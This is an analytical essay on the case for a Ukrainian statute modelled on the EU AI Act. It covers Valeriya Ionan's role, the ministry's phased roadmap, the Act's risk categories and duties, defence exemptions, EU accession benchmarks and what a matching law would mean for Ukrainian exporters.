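# Valeriya Ionan's case for harmonising Ukrainian AI law with the EU AI Act

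## Who Valeriya Ionan is and what she has argued about AI law

Valeriya Ionan is a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur who was deputy minister of digital transformation from 2019 to 2025, responsible for European integration. In 2024 the European Union passed a general law on artificial intelligence, the EU AI Act. Ukraine wants to join the EU and will have to decide when and how to align its own law with the Act. Ionan's ministry said in 2023 that Ukraine should pass a national version of the Act, but only once the EU's law was in place and Ukrainian companies had had time to prepare. Ionan is connected with this position mainly because she represented the ministry in its dealings with the EU. Almost all the published arguments for it come from two colleagues, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister until January 2026, and Oleksandr Bornyakov, a fellow deputy minister who then became acting minister.

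Ionan came to government from business. According to Mastercard's short biography, *Valeriya Ionan*, she launched Quadrate 28, a company that supplied marketing, sales, HR and finance teams on request, and co-founded MC Today, an online magazine for entrepreneurs. She joined the ministry at 28, in the year it opened, according to OpenForum Europe's *Valeriya Ionan*. The ministry's best-known product is Diia, an app and web portal that Ukrainians use to carry identity documents, pay taxes and register businesses. Ionan ran Diia's education and small-business branches and coordinated WINWIN, the national innovation strategy to 2030. She also led the ministry's European integration team, which is the part of her job relevant to AI law.

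She left the post in 2025 after almost six years. As dev.ua's *Deputy Minister of Digital Transformation Valeria Ionan is leaving the position* reported, she stayed on as an adviser to Fedorov, who was then also deputy prime minister. When Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026 she went with him, to advise on international projects, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov's former deputy at the Ministry of Digital Transformation became his advisor*. Her current profile, the Atlantic Council's *Valeriya Ionan*, lists her as a nonresident senior fellow at that American think tank, an independent consultant to governments and companies, and a voluntary adviser to both the defence minister and her old ministry. So since 2025 she has advised on Ukrainian digital policy without holding an office that decides it. (Valeriia Koval, a later deputy minister, is a different person.)

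### Candidate countries, EU regulations and the AI Act

Ukraine has been a candidate for EU membership since June 2022, which means that the EU's governments have accepted its application but it has not yet joined. To become a member, it must adopt the acquis, the whole body of EU law, and show that its courts and agencies can enforce it. A candidate can negotiate timing and transition periods but can hardly change the content. The process begins with screening, where officials from both sides compare national law with EU law, one field at a time. Digital policy falls under chapter 10 of the negotiations. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Digital Drive Moves EU Accession Forward*, Ukrainian officials reviewed around 120 EU legislative acts and sent the European Commission more than 120 pages of answers on nearly 50 topics. A two-day meeting in Brussels then covered 14 areas, including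 roaming charges, semiconductors and artificial intelligence. Ionan chaired the meeting for the Ukrainian side, and Bornyakov presented the part on AI.

EU law comes mainly in two forms. A directive sets a result and a deadline, and each member state writes its own statute to get there. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national statute. Neither binds a country outside the Union, so a candidate that wants the same rules before it joins has to write them into its own statutes, even where the EU's version is a regulation. Ukraine is doing this with data protection. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that works on digital government, has described a Ukrainian bill aligned with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which had passed its first reading in parliament. It put Ukraine's progress on NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity, at around 80%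 of the requirements. A Ukrainian analogue of the AI Act would, like the data protection bill, be a national statute modelled on an EU regulation. Most of it would be temporary, because the EU's own text would take effect in Ukraine on the day of accession and displace it.

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has been in force since 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to people's safety and rights. It bans a few, imposes heavy duties on others, requires only transparency for some, and leaves most alone. These duties take effect in stages, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those for high-risk systems. EU bodies and national authorities share supervision, and European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) notes that Ukraine will have to designate its own authorities. Ukraine has no general AI statute yet. CEDEM (2025),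 a Ukrainian think tank, listed the "absence or imperfection of legal regulation of AI" among the country's problems in this field, along with low investment and the lack of agreed ethical criteria.

### What Ionan has said about AI and the EU

Ionan came closest to the subject in *Why Ukraine leads the way on digital integration with the EU* (Ionan, 2024), a signed article in *The Parliament Magazine* dated 21 October 2024, when she was deputy minister. She wrote that Ukraine's progress in several fields, including AI, was in line with the EU's Digital Decade strategy, which sets digital targets for 2030. She added that Ukraine was not only preparing to meet EU standards but "contributing to shaping them". Her examples were digital passports, the Diia app and Ukraine's part in trials of a European digital identity wallet. She argued for letting Ukraine in, but did not mention the AI Act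 or a Ukrainian AI law, or give a view on risk categories, prohibited practices or timing.

While in office, Ionan also commented on European law outside AI. Digital State UA quotes her as saying of the chapter 10 screening that digital transformation can become "a key driver of Ukraine’s EU accession". In *European Union Supports Ukraine’s Digital Path to the EU*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), she pointed out that Ukraine was the first non-EU country whose digital signature met the requirements of eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identity. Documents signed through Diia can therefore be recognised across the EU.

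When Ionan has talked about AI itself, she has talked about how to use more of it. While deputy minister, she said in The Odessa Journal's *Ministry of Digital Transformation launches Ukraine's first AI Center of Excellence* that such centres would research innovations, run pilot projects and attract investors. A longer interview, which first ran in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, was published by GovStack on 26 February 2025 as *Interview with the Deputy Minister for European Integration of Ukraine*. In it she described AI tools that anticipate what citizens need from the state, and a country with AI in every sector "from defense to education, from healthcare to the economy". Although the interview gives her title as deputy minister for European integration, it doesn't discuss the AI Act.

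It also did not come up later in 2025, when FORWARD, a Google magazine on European technology policy, interviewed her as Fedorov's adviser. In the interview, *From Crisis to Digital Power*, she said Ukraine's ambition was to become "one of the top three countries globally in AI development and implementation ...". She mentioned a national AI strategy then in preparation and a language model trained on Ukrainian data. Her only reference to regulation was to a chatbot for small businesses that would soon help them "navigate regulations".

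Her more recent remarks are similar. D'Anieri (2026), in *The West can learn from Ukraine's AI future vision beyond the battlefield*, retold the history of Ukraine's AI regulation policy and credited the policy to Fedorov. He quoted Ionan not on that policy but on AI agents in government, which she thinks can handle complexity "at a scale no workforce can match". On 12 November 2026 she published a column in 24 Канал, *Завдання, які ШІ може робити за вас вже сьогодні* ("Tasks that AI can already do for you today"), on building a virtual team of assistants out of AI tools. In it she complained that people still judge AI by how well ChatGPT writes letters, which she compared to judging the internet by email alone.

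Ionan does not call for a Ukrainian counterpart of the AI Act in these statements, or say that Ukraine should wait for the EU before passing one. It's quite possible that she has said so elsewhere, since she has given many talks and interviews and also writes a newsletter, but the present record doesn't justify attributing the argument to her. She did hold the European integration post in a ministry that had adopted this policy, and nothing she is known to have said conflicts with it.

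### The ministry's argument and its four claims

Fedorov made the case at greatest length in *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, an essay for the Atlantic Council's American and European readers. He wrote it in late 2023, shortly after the ministry presented its roadmap for AI regulation. More than 60 Ukrainian companies had registered as active in AI, he said, and the true number was higher. The government wanted to avoid over-regulation and keep the industry growing, so it would introduce regulation in two steps.

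For the first two or three years there would be no mandatory requirements or penalties. The state would give companies tools to assess the risks of their own products, guidelines on ethical design, voluntary codes of conduct for those willing to do more, and a regulatory sandbox, where they could test products under supervision against the future law. National legislation in line with the AI Act would follow. Fedorov called this a bottom-up approach. He described future AI regulation as "inevitable" and wrote that the eventual rules should give the highest level of human rights protection, but he wanted the voluntary measures to come first.

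Taken together with the ministry's other publications, the essay yields four claims:

1. Joining the EU will require Ukraine to adopt these rules.
2. Rules that match the EU's will help Ukrainian companies sell there.
3. Binding rules adopted too early would do harm.
4. Ukraine should therefore prepare its companies first and legislate after the EU has done so.

The first argument, that EU membership obliges Ukraine to adopt the AI Act, has the most support in Ionan's own words, but that support is indirect. She has said that digital reform helps Ukraine towards membership, which is a different claim. The obligation follows more from her work than from her statements, since the screening she chaired was meant to find which Ukrainian laws fall short of the acquis. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine has been more direct, presenting the policy as a chance to integrate into the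 EU by "synchronizing its AI legislation with European standards". Fedorov writes of "effective integration" in his essay but never mentions accession. D'Anieri, looking back in 2026, tied the later law to the accession talks.

The market access argument comes from Fedorov, who wrote that with aligned rules Ukrainian technology companies "will be able to enter European markets with ease". Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap* reported a slightly different version, in which a law similar to the AI Act would create identical legal regimes in Ukraine and the EU, simplify cooperation with European partners and bring in investment. Ionan has not said this about AI, but her remark on digital signatures follows the same reasoning, in that Ukraine met an EU requirement and something made in Ukraine became usable across the Union. The remark shows that she knew the mechanism at first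 hand, but not that it works for AI products, which need more than mutual recognition of a signature.

The claim that early rules do harm comes from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, and there is no statement from Ionan making it. Fedorov called the rapid adoption of regulations "always risky" in fast-moving fields. Bornyakov said in a ministry announcement, "Any drastic moves regarding innovation may slow down the development of the sector." The White Paper on AI regulation, which the ministry published in June 2024, added a wartime reason. It called for as much deregulation as possible for the sake of Ukraine's development and left defence products unregulated. Ionan's enthusiasm for AI adoption does not show that she agrees with the ministry, because a person can want AI in every public service and also want binding rules for it early.

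The recommendation to prepare first and legislate later also comes from the ministry. Bornyakov said that companies would get ready for the requirements, and then Ukraine would adopt "a law analogous to the European AI Act". The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's original announcement in October 2023, *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine*, set out the same order and quoted Fedorov. The ministry also proposed that the law copy the EU's sorting by risk. According to the International Bar Association's summary of the White Paper in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, the future law would set each company's obligations by the level of risk its system poses.

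The recommendation involves two delays, one for companies and one for Ukraine's parliament. In his essay, Fedorov explained why companies need time. He gave no reason for parliament to wait for the EU's institutions, beyond the obvious one that a country can't align its law with a text still under negotiation, as the AI Act was in the autumn of 2023. PYMNTS's *Ukraine’s AI Regulations Set to Debut in 2024* (2023) described this second delay in its coverage of the roadmap, reporting that Ukraine would bring out its rules only after Europe had.

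The policy shifted after Ionan left the ministry. On 18 June 2025, at a public event covered in NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025), Fedorov said it would be difficult for Ukraine to regulate AI as the EU does, because Ukraine lacked a developed AI market that needed strict rules. He accepted that businesses still needed some legal framework and left the details to the coming AI strategy. This position differs noticeably from the "identical legal regimes" of 2023. The next day Ionan, by then his adviser, gave welcoming remarks at a meeting on Ukraine's digital reforms, described in EEAS's *Legislation, E-Services, Education*.

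The ministry then moved back towards EU rules. In July 2025 it began a partnership, supported by the European Commission, to align Ukraine's approach with the AI Act, and the first workshops drew more than 150 participants that October, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *AI regulation* (2025). By June 2026, dev.ua reported, a working group at the ministry was discussing a dedicated AI law to be drafted that year. Bornyakov was running the ministry by then, and Ionan was a voluntary adviser to it.

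## What a Ukrainian counterpart of the AI Act would contain

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (June 2024) is probably still the fullest guide to what the ministry wants in its planned AI law. It proposes a law "analogous to the EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation", but it is only a consultation document and carries a notice that it does not count as a public policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making.

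Here, a national analogue of the EU AI Act means a Ukrainian statute that reproduces the Act's main rules before Ukraine joins the EU. A practical test is whether a product would fall into the same category and carry the same duties in Kyiv as in Warsaw, even though a different authority enforces them.

A word-for-word copy of the Act would go further than harmonisation requires, because many of its articles concern the European Commission's powers or cooperation between member states and would have no effect in a Ukrainian statute. A looser law based on the same principles would fall short of harmonisation. It might require AI to be fair and transparent and leave courts and ministries to work out the rest, which is roughly how the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI works. Voluntary codes of conduct would fall even further short, since a company that breaks one risks only its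 reputation. The ministry promotes such codes for now, but it wrote that non-binding tools are no alternative to binding law, in a passage reproduced in AGORA's *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)* (2024), an archived copy of the document's later chapters.

### The Act's risk categories

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, so the same technology can be illegal in one product and almost unregulated in another. The strictest category is the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. The original eight bans, whose text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Digital Omnibus added two more. The Act now prohibits:

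- manipulating people, through subliminal or deceptive techniques, into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploiting a person's age, disability or poverty in a similarly harmful way
- social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime
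- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar traits
- identifying people in public places by live facial recognition or other biometrics for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions
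- generating realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent
- generating child sexual abuse material

The last two bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. They cover apps designed to undress people in photographs, and also general image generators that users can easily and repeatedly get to produce such material, if the company selling them has not built in reasonable safeguards. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mention refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by setting out to make the material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or pictures of unidentifiable people.

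High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's duties apply to them. Some are safety components of products that already need safety checks, such as toys and medical devices. Others appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The maker has to control risks, check its data, document the system and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Organisations that use the system have duties too. *New EU rules on AI content transparency enter into force*, a notice for Ukrainian municipalities, describes software that helps allocate social benefits. An EU town that used it would have to put a human in charge, keep logs and assess the effect on residents' rights.

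A third category carries only transparency duties. Chatbots have to tell people they are dealing with a machine, deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content needs a machine-readable mark. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Everything else is minimal risk. *AI Act overview* (2024) lists spam filters and AI-enabled video games in this category and describes it as unregulated. That is nearly right, but any organisation that supplies AI or uses it professionally must take some measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus made clear that the organisation need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

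### General-purpose models and fines

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules because one model can end up in thousands of products. The developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act also classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Ukrainian-language model that Ionan mentioned in 2025 may well come under the basic duties.

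The AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking one of the Article 5 bans, and at €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties. The higher figure applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which the lower one does. Under EU rules, a Ukrainian start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000 for a prohibited system and €60,000 for neglecting the high-risk duties. Ukraine's parliament would have to decide whether to adopt the same caps.

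### What the White Paper would take over

The ministry wanted the binding law to scale duties to risk, bring some provisions into force later than others, and set up a supervisory body.

EU officials influenced this design. According to the AGORA copy, they told Ukraine and Moldova at a meeting in April 2024 not to leave AI unregulated until accession, when the Act would apply directly. They wanted Ukraine to transpose the Act (write its rules into national law) early and to have a working supervisory body by the day it joined. They also said the Council of Europe convention would not be an adequate substitute. But they set no dates for individual provisions, which the ministry interpreted as allowing a phased start.

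The White Paper doesn't settle which provisions would wait. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine expected delays mainly for those that impose obligations and "cover the vast majority of AI systems". Read literally, this is odd, since the Act leaves most systems unregulated. The ministry may have meant that the general duties would start after the bans, as they did in the EU. It said Ukraine could leave a provision out for a time but should not replace it with another country's rule, because Ukraine would later have to undo the mix of rules.

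The ministry argued that a supervisory body was needed because enforcing a ban only through the courts would be too slow. It compared AI to illegal content online, which does harm with every view until someone takes it down. A regulator could order a company to stop a discriminatory practice while it was still going on.

Some of the Act could not be carried over into Ukrainian law, most clearly the role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) also made the Office the sole supervisor of most systems built on a model from the same provider, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. Ukraine's parliament can't give the Office powers in Ukraine or instruct it to act there. It could give a Ukrainian regulator similar legal powers, but that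 regulator would have much less leverage over OpenAI or Google than an authority that can restrict access to the EU market.

The White Paper proposed an agreement with four of these companies, under which Ukrainian NGOs would pass on users' complaints for priority review. The ministry estimated that this could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations. But that figure is a share of the market for AI platforms, and there is no reason to think that violations are spread in the same proportions.

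Other parts of the Act depend on institutions or laws outside it. Member states notify the Commission of the bodies that may certify high-risk products, and a Ukrainian statute alone could not add a Ukrainian body to that list. The ban on child abuse material has an exception for people with a legal defence under national law, such as investigators, so Ukraine would have to supply the defence. The Act also relies on the GDPR and on EU product safety law, so a Ukrainian analogue would have gaps wherever Ukraine had not yet adopted those.

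A Ukrainian statute would also have to be updated as the AI Act changes. One copied from the 2024 text would lack the nudification ban. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law, and has to review both that list and the prohibitions regularly. Ukraine's parliament would need to either amend its own statute after each change or let the government do so by decree.

### A CV-screening tool from Kyiv

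Suppose Ukraine has a law that closely follows the EU AI Act. A company in Kyiv makes and sells Ukrainian employers a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list.

The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, uses hiring tools as an example. The Act has an exception for systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but it never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics. Scoring applicants is profiling, so the tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

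As the maker, or "provider" in the Act's terms, the company has the heaviest duties. It must first work out how the tool could harm applicants and reduce those risks, then check whether the training data is relevant and free of bias. In Ukraine, a tool that learned from past hiring decisions might mark down people with a gap in their CV after February 2022, many of whom were refugees or soldiers. To test for bias against disabled applicants, the company might need health data. The Omnibus permits its use only if synthetic or anonymised data won't do, and the company must restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

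The company must also write technical documentation, though small firms are to get a simplified form for this under the Omnibus. The tool has to keep logs and come with clear instructions, and a recruiter must be able to understand and overrule its rankings. The company has to test the tool's accuracy and security and set up a quality management system proportionate to the company's size. If it built the tool on another firm's language model, it will need information from that firm to do much of this.

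The next step is the conformity assessment, which the company does itself for employment tools, without an outside certifier. The company signs a declaration, marks and registers the product, and after the sale must monitor the tool and report serious incidents. In the EU, these duties do not apply to employment systems until 2 December 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

An employer that uses the tool is a "deployer", with lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge and tell applicants that it is using the system. Vladyslav Kaprytsia (2026), a Ukrainian technology lawyer writing in the newspaper *Закон і Бізнес* ("Law and Business"), warns that a firm that sells someone else's high-risk system under its own brand becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties.

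If the same company made a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, it would mainly have to make sure customers knew they were talking to a machine. A spam filter would bring no specific duties beyond staff AI literacy, but a filter that discarded job applications would be high-risk. A social-scoring system would be illegal however well the company documented it. One example is software that combines residents' unpaid fines with their neighbours' complaints so that a city can move "unreliable" families down the queue for a kindergarten. A bank's credit score is normally legal, though high-risk, because it uses financial history for a financial decision.

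### Defence and the wartime objection

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine wanted to leave defence unregulated because restricting military AI unilaterally would only put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia, which would not do the same. It thought only international law could regulate such systems effectively. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), also leaves out systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

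Oleksii Kostenko, who heads a laboratory on immersive technologies and law at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, thinks European rules are the wrong model. In an article for ZN.UA on 6 August 2026, he wrote that the EU made its law for a world where AI picks music, assesses loan applications and sorts CVs. Ukrainian AI guides drones to truck convoys a hundred kilometres behind the front and finds targets by itself over the last few hundred metres. He wants Ukraine's law to adopt "defensive acceleration", an idea from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In its summary of the article, ZN.UA describes this as deliberately steering technology towards making defence cheaper than attack. Kostenko's example is an interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a million-dollar missile.

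The military exclusion answers a good part of this. Every weapon Kostenko describes falls outside the AI Act and would also fall outside a faithful Ukrainian analogue. Ukrainians still apply for loans and jobs during the war, and it's hard to see why they should have less protection because the army uses AI for something else. Defensive acceleration is mostly a policy on what the state should fund and buy, so it would fit better in a defence procurement law than in a product safety statute.

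The Act's exemption for "exclusively" military uses causes trouble for products that also have civilian uses. Suppose a Ukrainian firm sells the same navigation software to the army for drones and to an electricity company for inspecting power lines. The civilian sale brings the software under the Act. The Act may require little of the firm if the software only photographs power lines, since that is probably minimal risk. But if the electricity company used it as a safety component in running the grid, the software would be high-risk, and the firm would have the full set of duties for a product it also needs to update quickly for the front. A Ukrainian law could help by letting the firm keep separate military and civilian versions, with duties only for the civilian one.

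Civilian security is harder to legislate for. A railway station might, for example, have cameras with live facial recognition. If the security service uses them only to look for Russian saboteurs, that is national security and the Act doesn't apply. If the police use them to look for wanted criminals, the ban in Article 5 applies, with exceptions for certain serious crimes, imminent threats to life and the search for missing people. If officials use them to find men who are avoiding mobilisation, the purpose is arguably military, but the people under surveillance are civilians in a public place. Ukraine's legislators would need to settle that last case, although the EU's did not.

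The Act lets authorities allow a high-risk system into use for a limited time before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. Ukraine could use this for civil defence, for instance to deploy a new tool that helps dispatch ambulances after a missile strike. This exemption would not lift any of the Act's prohibitions.

According to the Ukrainian news site Статус, Kostenko also wants the law to set clear limits on the state's use of AI and guarantee citizens' rights, so that defence technology does not lead to excessive state control. An analogue of the AI Act would do this for the police and social services, but copying the Act's exclusion would leave the army and the intelligence services without any such limits. Ukraine could still write its own rules for them without conflicting with harmonisation, because the AI Act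 leaves that field to national law. The obstacle is the ministry's view that Ukraine should not restrict its military AI while Russia can use whatever it likes.

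## Whether EU accession and market access require a matching law

Ukraine can't complete its negotiations with the EU on digital policy until its AI law matches the EU's. But a Ukrainian company can sell AI products in the EU without any Ukrainian AI law, as long as it follows the EU's. The ministry has usually presented accession and market access together as reasons for a Ukrainian version of the AI Act, but the accession argument is much stronger.

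### What the EU asked for and what Ukraine promised

Accession negotiations have 35 chapters, 33 of them grouped into six clusters, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives full set of accession criteria from EU*. The EU sets benchmarks for each chapter and closes it only when the candidate has met them. Ukraine's benchmarks came from the screening meetings, one of which Ionan chaired. The meetings ended in September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Ukraine 2025 Report* (2025). Krupka's *Ukraine receives full set of EU accession conditions* (2026) reported that Ukraine received the conditions for the last three clusters on 17 March 2026. One of these clusters contains chapter 10, on digital policy. SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) described harmonisation with European AI standards as one of the conditions.

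According to the transcript of a meeting of parliament's digital committee on 30 June 2026, Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, read out the two benchmarks that Ukraine must meet for chapter 10. Benchmark 10.1 requires Ukraine to align its law with the EU acquis on electronic communications, digital services and markets, trust services, cybersecurity, data, semiconductors, artificial intelligence and audiovisual media. Benchmark 10.2 requires it to show that it has the administrative capacity to enforce that law. AI is one of the eight areas in benchmark 10.1, not a separate condition, but nothing in the wording allows Ukraine to leave an area out.

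Kachka read the benchmarks as setting no date for an AI law. Ukraine set its own date in the National Programme for adapting its legislation to EU law, which answers the benchmarks and was approved by the government on 1 April 2026. The programme's target for passing the AI law is December 2028, though Kachka told the committee that earlier would be better. According to parliament's research service, another government plan requires the ministry to submit a bill to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. In October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine gave a looser deadline of 2030 for adapting the legislation, which is compatible with the other two dates.

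It's less clear how closely the Ukrainian law has to match. At the June meeting Kira Rudyk, a member of the committee, asked whether the Commission still wanted Ukraine to adopt an act that, she said, many European countries now consider excessive. Kachka replied that he had heard public debate about over-regulation in the EU but had no clear instructions to do less. He said Ukraine had to meet the EU's norms as fully as possible, without waiting for the EU to change them. He compared accession to a game in which a player needs a certain score, preferably 100%, to reach the next level.

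A few minutes later he was more relaxed. He called the AI Act a "façade act", meaning a law that newspapers discuss, and said its practical purpose was to make the member states' systems work together. He said Ukraine could have its own model as long as it fitted the EU's "socket". He advised MPs to look at the underlying principles, such as fundamental rights and data protection, because these would last longer than the Act's details.

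Under the socket comparison, Ukraine probably has some freedom over institutions and procedure, but it's hard to see how a law without the high-risk duties could fit. According to NV, Fedorov said in June 2025 that Ukraine "definitely won't adopt European acts word for word". That would conflict with the benchmark if he meant lighter duties rather than just different wording.

Kachka said Ukraine had agreed with the Commission to leave out some public procurement rules for now, because people could abuse them in a market that wasn't ready. But he did not want to do the same in chapter 10, which he thought Ukraine could close quickly if it aligned fully. The details will probably come from the Commission's "explanatory briefings". European Pravda's *Full EU benchmarks for Ukraine* (2026) describes these as meetings where the Commission discusses, on the member states' behalf, what the EU expects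 under each criterion.

The EU will close chapter 10 only after Ukraine has met interim benchmarks on the rule of law and corruption. These benchmarks belong to the first cluster. The EU set out its position on that cluster on 12 June 2026, in the Council of the EU's *European Union Common Position* (2026). Kachka said Albania took two years to meet its interim benchmarks. In his most optimistic scenario, Ukraine closes its chapters and moves to signing an accession treaty in 2027, but he called it more realistic for Ukraine to finish in 2028 and join in 2030.

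A law passed in December 2028 would be just about in time for the realistic scenario but too late for the optimistic one. Passing it sooner would not by itself bring membership forward, because the rule-of-law conditions come first and the EU still had not opened the cluster containing chapter 10 in June. As late as 10 October, InternetUA reported that a French minister hoped the EU would open new clusters within days. But if Ukraine met all the other conditions quickly, the lack of an AI law could prevent chapter 10 from being closed.

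### The direct-application objection

One objection to a national analogue is that Ukraine would have to do a lot of drafting during a war, and the EU's own text would displace most of the result on the day Ukraine joins. If the law came in December 2028 and membership in 2030, the analogue would last between one and two years. If parliament gave companies two years to prepare for the high-risk duties, as the EU originally did, those duties might never take effect under Ukrainian law.

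The usual reply is that building institutions takes longer than writing laws. EU officials made this point in April 2024, when they told Ukraine to have a working supervisor by the day it joined. An official at the June 2026 committee meeting gave the same reason for the 2028 target, saying that Ukraine could pass the law sooner but also had to set up the regulator and hire and train staff.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation noted in its White Paper that Britain planned to spend £10 million just on strengthening its existing regulators for AI, and thought Ukraine could not find even a proportionate sum during the war. It also expected a shortage of qualified staff. Companies need time too, because some of the required evidence is hard to produce afterwards. A developer that kept no record of where its training data came from may be unable to reconstruct one three years later.

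The government prefers a single digital regulator built on NKEK, which already regulates electronic communications. Kachka said the EU does not require a single body. Its laws repeatedly call for an independent regulator, but one body can do several of these jobs if they don't conflict. Officials had not yet decided whether AI regulation would be one of those jobs. Whatever they choose, the staff and procedures would carry over into EU membership, even though most of the statute would not. This seems to me the best answer to the objection.

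The need for institutions explains why Ukraine should start before it joins, but it does not quite justify copying the whole Act. Ukraine could build a regulator with a much shorter law that created the body, enacted the prohibitions and the transparency duties, and left the rest until accession. Inspectors would still have real cases to practise on, though fewer. Benchmark 10.1 rules this out because it covers the acquis on AI without distinguishing between its parts, so the need for a full analogue comes from the EU's condition.

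Ukraine is also building some capacity without a law. In October 2025, staff from the electronic communications regulator took part in workshops on the AI Act that the Ministry of Digital Transformation ran with EU support. Later that month, Ukraine attended its first high-level meeting of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The title of the ministry's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025) slightly overstates Ukraine's role, since the Commission gave it observer status, which lets it join discussions but not vote. At the meeting, the Ukrainian delegation asked for help with its regulatory sandbox and its future regulator. Officials can see how other countries interpret the rules by attending, but they don't gain experience of enforcing them.

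### Selling the CV-screening tool to a Polish employer

The AI Act applies according to where a system is sold or used, regardless of where its developer is based. It covers a Kyiv company that puts an AI system on the EU market, or that runs one in Ukraine if people in the EU use the output. IT Ukraine Association's *Key Points of the ITU Legal Talks ‘The AI Act’* (2025), a summary of a legal briefing for the industry, lists Ukrainian developers, companies that modify AI systems and professional users among those the Act can cover. Ukraine's parliament cannot exempt them from the Act or give them additional rights in the EU.

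If the company that makes the CV-screening tool sells it to an employer in Kraków, the company becomes a provider of a high-risk system in the EU. From December 2027 it has all the provider's duties under EU law, from the conformity assessment to registration. It must also appoint a representative based in the EU to keep the documents available and deal with the authorities. These duties would still apply if the company kept the software on a server in Kyiv and emailed the ranked list of applicants to Kraków, because the employer would be using the output in Poland.

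The employer has its own duties as a deployer and will want the Ukrainian company's help with them. Kaprytsia thinks the main risk for most Ukrainian service companies is contractual rather than regulatory, because EU clients will pass their obligations on to them. The Polish contract might require the company to hand over logs, report faults within a day and pay for any losses if a rejected applicant sues. Ukrainian law wouldn't remove these clauses either.

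Whether a Ukrainian analogue would help this company depends on what it replaces:

| Ukrainian law | Rules for sales in Ukraine | Rules for sales in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| No AI law | No AI-specific duties | EU AI Act |
| A different AI law | Separate Ukrainian duties | EU AI Act |
| A matching AI law | Nearly the same duties as in the EU | EU AI Act |

A matching law is better for the exporter than a different one, because the company could use one risk assessment and one set of technical documents for both markets, with small changes. The argument about identical legal regimes is therefore an argument only against Ukraine inventing its own rules. Ukraine currently has no general AI law, and compared with that, a matching law adds duties at home without removing any in Poland.

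*Position paper on implementation of EU legislation in Ukraine*, by the Union of Entrepreneurs and Employers, a Polish business association, warns that differences in digital regulation could obstruct trade between Ukraine and the EU. This is plausible where the rules conflict, but less so where Ukraine has no rule, since an exporter can then follow the EU's.

A matching law would help the company in some practical ways. It could ask a Ukrainian regulator what counts as adequate human oversight and get an answer in Ukrainian, and local lawyers and auditors would learn the rules because all their clients needed them. Ukrainian employers would start asking for the same documents as the Polish one, so the company could spread the cost of preparing them over more sales. A small firm might well find this help worth having, but the ministry's voluntary tools can provide part of it without a law.

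The law could not make Ukrainian approval valid in the EU. Whatever the regulator in Kyiv thought of the tool, the Polish authorities would still ask for the EU documents and could order the company to take it off the Polish market. This matters fairly little for the CV-screening tool, because the company carries out its own conformity assessment. It matters more for products such as software that reads X-rays, which normally need an outside certifier called a notified body. Under Article 39 of the Act, a certificate from a Ukrainian body would count only if an agreement between the EU and Ukraine covered it.

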